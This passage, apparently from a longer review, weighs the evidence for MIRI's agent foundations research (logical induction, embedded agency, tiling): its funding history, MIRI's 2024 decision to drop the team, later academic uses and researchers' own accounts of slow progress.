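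In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2,652,500 over two years, including money added that November. It saw the pros and cons much as before, and a committee set the amount by combining its members' judgements. The grant therefore provides almost no new evidence about the research. Like the 2017 grant, it was for general support, and by then MIRI was putting most of its effort into other work.

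### MIRI's own verdict

From 2017 to 2020 MIRI concentrated on new research directions that involved much more engineering. Garrabrant, Demski and a few colleagues continued agent foundations on a smaller scale. At the end of 2020 Soares announced that the engineering-heavy research had largely failed. His announcement did not assess logical induction or embedded agency. However, the decision to shift the main effort in 2017 suggests that MIRI's leaders already hoped for more from other work.

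In 2022 MIRI said it would make sure that any idea with even a little hope got funding, and would commit the whole organisation to an idea with a significant amount of hope. Several lines of research met the lower standard, but MIRI knew of none, at MIRI or elsewhere, that met the higher one. Agent foundations did no worse by these standards than the rest of the field.

Public communication and policy had become MIRI's top priority, according to its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the alignment problem in time and had grown somewhat more hopeful about an international agreement to halt the most advanced AI development. It still promised to support some technical research.

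MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave MIRI at the end of that month. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results soon enough. The leadership had considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own funds, but decided against both. MIRI praised the team for "some stellar work over the years".

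MIRI's decision to stop sponsoring agent foundations appeared to be about time. One reader of the announcement questioned this, because if MIRI succeeded in halting AI development, slow theoretical research would be an obvious use of the extra years. Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at MIRI, replied that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. He added that MIRI still sponsored other alignment research and that he was glad the field existed. His answer implies that the leaders had compared agent foundations with other research and found it less promising, which is closer to a judgement of the work itself. But this is one employee's account of what his superiors thought. It gives no technical reasons, and outsiders cannot check it as they could check a review of a proof.

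### Who has paid since 2024

For a while the researchers had to find their own money. Demski wrote on Manifund, a website through which donors fund individual projects, that he applied to two funds in mid-2024 after losing his post. The Survival and Flourishing Fund advanced him $10,000 and then turned him down, and the Long-Term Future Fund had not given him a definite answer when he wrote. He was asking for $144,000 for a year's work. A private donor agreed to give about $100,000, and small supporters contributed about $2,000 a month. Demski gives no reasons for the refusal, so it cannot be treated as a judgement of quality. His experience does show that the field's reputation was not enough to secure a salary from the usual funders, even for one of its two best-known researchers.

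The situation changed in 2026, when Gillen announced in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that he would work with Demski, Garrabrant, Sam Eisenstat and Kaarel Hänni at a new organisation, Resolution. Researchers from the alignment team of Britain's AI Security Institute and from the research group Timaeus had launched it that June. Resolution is betting that theory will make alignment research easier to automate, because proofs are much better than experiments for judging which automated work is worth pursuing.

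Resolution's only initial funder is Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that refused MIRI the larger sum in 2016. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is certain and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. The announcement does not mention agent foundations, so it does not show that the funder has reversed its 2016 verdict. Resolution argues that AI systems can now do nontrivial theoretical work, and that rigorous research needs far more money to keep up with the companies building advanced AI.

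The hiring is better evidence about agent foundations than the grant is, because Resolution's founders do technical alignment research themselves and chose to employ the people MIRI had let go. But they share the team's taste for theory and planned to grow to 40 to 80 staff within two years, so they were more receptive than the computer science professors were in 2016.

Gillen does not dispute MIRI's view of how much time is left. He writes that his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and that delaying or stopping the race towards it generally matters more than technical safety research. His team is continuing anyway, partly to find out whether AI can speed up the work.

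## Evidence from later use and from the researchers' own accounts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy published an argument about MIRI's research that can be tested against later events. He argued that if formal theories of reasoning were going to help with advanced AI, some should already help with existing AI, especially if advanced and existing AI turned out to be similar. Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete theory of this kind to predict, explain or fix the behaviour of a real system. His main examples were AIXI and Solomonoff induction, AIXI's prediction method, which favours worlds that shorter programs can generate. Both were close to what MIRI hoped to produce. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in mind.

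Dewey thought mature HRAD work had about a 20% chance of significantly helping developers build safe advanced AI if people did little other safety research. He lowered this to about 10% after accounting for the other research. He had more hope for training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He was also concerned that few AI researchers had become advocates of HRAD. He knew this could be misleading, since few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a large step forward for philosophy. He still wanted the research to continue at roughly its existing size, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

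Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combines ideas the field was already using, such as tree search and a preference for simple hypotheses. He preferred to compare HRAD with the work of Shannon and Bayes. Engineers seldom do exact Bayesian inference, but the theory helps them choose methods and judge whether they are getting closer to a solution. Soares expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way. Such indirect guidance leaves less evidence, so Dewey's test is harder to apply. The test is still possible, though, because the ideas of Shannon and Bayes appear constantly in other people's proofs and programs.

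### Who has built on the results

The closest academic successor to logical induction is a theory of choice. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, studied an agent that faces one decision after another and gets advice from many simple programs, called hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

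- In the long run, it must not overestimate its own rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent expects to get, the agent must have followed its advice often enough to show that the promises were too high.

An auction can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. A small regular allowance lets them bid again later. The procedure takes only slightly longer than running the hypotheses, which makes it much faster than the logical induction algorithm.

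The theory gives the right answer to a repeated version of the five-and-ten problem. A hypothesis that recommends taking the $10 and predicts a reward of $10 is always right, so from some day on the agent must expect at least $10. Because it cannot overestimate its reward on average, it must then take the $10 on almost every day. Under standard game theory, both players in a prisoner's dilemma should defect. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate, although the theory also allows many other outcomes.

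Oesterheld and colleagues use the ideas of logical induction but not logical inductors themselves. An agent that picked the best action according to an inductor's probabilities would have trouble evaluating actions it never takes. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of logical induction, had already listed such "counterpossibilities" as an open issue. Oesterheld and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the rewards of untaken options undefined. Their work is only partly independent evidence of uptake, because Demski is one of the three authors. They leave open whether their theory could improve any real system, and its guarantees, like those of logical induction, hold only in the limit.

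*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a 2020 research agenda, discusses logical induction but does not use it in a proof or an experiment. It also specifies what is missing: upper limits on what a bounded reasoner can achieve, and estimates of how much computation a task will need. A theory with both could make some machine learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results.

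The best example of outsiders relying on MIRI's mathematics came from Google in 2025. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, co-written by Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, cites *Embedded Agency* only as motivation, for the view that an agent should model itself as part of its world. But its construction depends on the reflective oracles that Benya Fallenstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, which the Google team calls a "landmark".

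Google's agents predict their own actions and observations. An agent playing a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself therefore treats its own decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate. The team proved that such agents settle into a new kind of equilibrium, in which each does the best it can given its beliefs about itself and the others. The work is theoretical, but the team considers it relevant to current AI agents, which also use a single model to predict actions and observations.

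The researcher who complained in 2026 that the logical induction criterion was too strong has also proposed deriving actions and preferences from it. Suppose a motor raises a robot's arm whenever a logical inductor becomes confident that the arm will rise. The inductor will learn that this belief makes itself true, and the proposal defines actions as beliefs of this kind. Preferences would come from the order in which the algorithm lists its traders, so an agent that keeps taking five dollars instead of ten because of an unlucky order would count as preferring five. The account of preferences is less convincing than the account of actions, because a theory that treats every mistake as a preference cannot identify mistakes. The proposal starts from theorems about an inductor's knowledge of its own beliefs, but so far it offers directions for research rather than new theorems or experiments.

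### Can the field do without experiments?

None of these successors has tested a theory on a working AI system. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) argues that the lack of experiments is not a defect. The powerful agents he wants to understand do not exist, building one as a test would be too dangerous, and he thinks existing models do not show the relevant behaviour. He compares the field to the theory of computation. Alan Turing worked out the limits of computing machines in 1936, apparently without needing experiments, and researchers developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer.

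The longest reply, from an anonymous commenter, objected that people remember the abstract mathematics that became useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. The commenter also argued that humans and current AI models both behave like agents in some respects, so a theory of agency should help explain them. If it doesn't, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first dangerous systems. Another commenter answered that most experiments don't produce anything useful either, and that thought alone has produced some of the most valuable concepts in science, such as Einstein's account of simultaneity.

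The Turing example shows that pure thought can produce a theory engineers later need, but it is also poor evidence that researchers can produce one on purpose. Altair described Turing as trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. One reader doubted this, suspecting that Turing's practical work grew out of his theory. Another recalled from a biography that Turing had designed the theory to solve a purely mathematical problem, and Altair admitted he was not very confident. It is also unclear whether agency resembles computation, which turned out to have an unusually neat theory. The commenter Mateusz Bagiński observed that agency might instead resemble the complex systems that researchers can understand only by simulating and measuring them.

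Altair said he constantly asks whether his assumptions are realistic and plans to test his theory once it makes strong claims. After more than three years he did not have such a theory, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. It is hard to fault him for not testing a theory he doesn't have yet, but his answer confirms that his research had not produced the kind of evidence Dewey asked for.

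### The objection from language models

Nate Showell, who also commented on Altair's article, compared agent foundations to string theory and wrote that the field had persistently failed to connect its idealised models to real systems. A more specific version of this criticism is that research before the era of language models assumed three things about advanced AI: its method of making decisions would be separate from its picture of the world, people would be able to understand that method, and the method would approach an ideal decision theory as the AI improved. In a language model, a single network does everything, and nobody can remove the part that decides and attach it to a different picture of the world. Larger models also make decisions in ways that are harder to understand.

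This is a good objection to treating the proof-searching agent of the five-and-ten problem as a description of future AI. Garrabrant has said that MIRI never meant such agents that way. MIRI studied them because they were the agents it could prove something about, and it hoped to learn about agency in general. The objection applies less to logical induction, which describes beliefs and contains no method of making decisions. But if the models are only a source of general lessons, somebody has to show that the lessons apply to language models.

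Cole Wyeth, who has worked on extensions of AIXI, offered some evidence of a connection. He had predicted that language models could approximate Solomonoff induction from the text in their prompts, without further training, and reported that they apparently can. He also cited an experiment in Bloem's *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025), which he had not yet studied, and called the overall evidence "very loose".

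Bloem proposed training a model before knowing what it would be used for. He passed random characters through neural networks with random settings, often several times, which gave the output some structure. He then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on about 20 million of these sequences. It did much better than chance on data it had not been trained on. On English and German text and on computer code, it also beat a simple statistical model that uses at most the five preceding characters, and larger networks did even better.

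On most of the artificial test data, however, the simple model did better. The network could not master a task in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse. After Bloem trained it further on Wikipedia or on code from the Linux operating system, it was about as accurate as a network without the random training. It reached that accuracy about a million examples sooner, not counting the 20 million random ones. Bloem calls the word "universal" a slight overstatement.

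The experiment partly answers Dewey, who had named Solomonoff induction as a theory without applications. It shows that the theory can guide the design of training data. But Ray Solomonoff developed the theory in the 1960s, long before MIRI existed, and Bloem's method does not depend on logical induction, Cartesian frames or factored sets. Bloem was also aiming for better prediction with less real data rather than for safety.

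*Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that even a network that came very close to Solomonoff induction would not inherit its guarantees. If a perfect Solomonoff predictor is altered to guess at random after certain histories to which it assigns extremely low probability, its predictions hardly change on average. But in a world where those histories are certain to occur, the errors add up. If the predictor gives that world a weight of one in a million, an average gap of a thousandth of a bit can allow a total squared error on the order of a thousand. This is a worst case, and real networks may behave better, but a good average score is not enough to show that the theory's guarantees hold for a trained model.

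### What the researchers say about their progress

These researchers know things outsiders don't, such as which attempts failed and which results remain unpublished. They also have reputations and salaries at stake, so their admissions are better evidence than their praise. During a discussion of MIRI's fundraising in 2025, someone asked which of its projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that the agent foundations team seemed to him "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. He gave no examples. The Google team's use of *Embedded Agency* supports his claim that the team's ideas influenced discussion, but that is a lower standard than being useful for building safe systems.

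Demski wrote in his request for funding, where he had good reason to sound optimistic, that the biggest problem with his research on tiling was that progress had been slow and would probably remain slow. He added that abstract research of this kind often takes decades to find concrete applications.

Tiling is the search for traits that an agent would keep if it could modify itself. Tiling has a simple solution for an agent that follows updateless decision theory. Such an agent acts on the policy that looked best before it had observed anything, so it has no reason to change its later self. But the simple proof requires the agent to know in advance exactly what its later self will do. Demski wants a more useful kind of trust, like the trust people place in a chess program they expect to win even though they cannot predict its moves.

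That requires reasoning under logical uncertainty, and logical induction does serve as a tool for this. One of Demski's colleagues proved a limited tiling result for agents based on it, and Demski believed he was close to combining it with updateless decision theory. He warned that even a full solution might reveal little about when people can trust AI, because it would mainly cover AI systems with exactly specified values. He knew of nobody else still working on tiling except the students he planned to teach, though another researcher posted a small result in May 2025.

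By mid-2025 Demski had taught four students, who helped him improve his latest paper, and had recorded a lecture series. MATS's *Abram Demski*, a profile from a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a second, more speculative line of work. In it, he tries to guess what advice for engineers would follow from a finished theory of trust, because the theory is not yet developed enough to provide it. MATS also lists a project that models human intellectual progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when the first should trust the second. Garrabrant published *Factored Space Models* with colleagues in 2024 and joined Resolution in 2026.

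In 2021, Garrabrant and John Wentworth discussed how much slow progress reveals about the difficulty of the problems. Wentworth, a researcher, was aiming at a general theory of agency and put the chance of success at about even. He admired MIRI's work but thought its pace was weak evidence of difficulty, because most of the work had concentrated on how a reasoner can reason about itself rather than aiming directly at such a theory. A general theory should also cover a bacterium, for example, and he expected logical induction to add little there to what older theories explained.

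Garrabrant replied that MIRI's researchers had been almost completely replaced twice, and that each new group had still been drawn to agency in general. He proposed giving MIRI's lack of progress at least as much weight as if it had spent half as long on Wentworth's own goal. MIRI had averaged about four publicly visible agent foundations researchers over the previous decade, so half of that effort comes to about 20 person-years. Garrabrant agreed that so little work should not change anyone's estimate very much, and Wentworth accepted the comparison. Garrabrant's estimate is more credible because he had nothing to gain by insisting that his own team's difficulties were informative.

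Wentworth had expected fairly fast progress from aiming directly at the general theory, so his later experience is a further test. His 2025 update to *The Plan* reports that he and his collaborators spent most of 2023 and 2024 on "natural latents", a mathematical account of how different observers can arrive at the same simplified description of a system. The update calls this arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and says the team was still looking for the next one. One foothold in four years is some progress, but not the fast progress he expected, which suggests that MIRI's choice of targets was not the main reason its work went slowly.

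AI may now speed up the work, as Resolution hopes. Demski raised the same possibility in his funding request, though he noted that the help might come too late. AI is most likely to help where a question is already precise, because a computer can then check a proposed proof. Parts of agent foundations are already that precise, and Demski thinks the clearest open problems in tiling are those involving logical uncertainty. Altair is still looking for the right mathematical objects to study, and he cannot use a proof checker to test whether he has found them.
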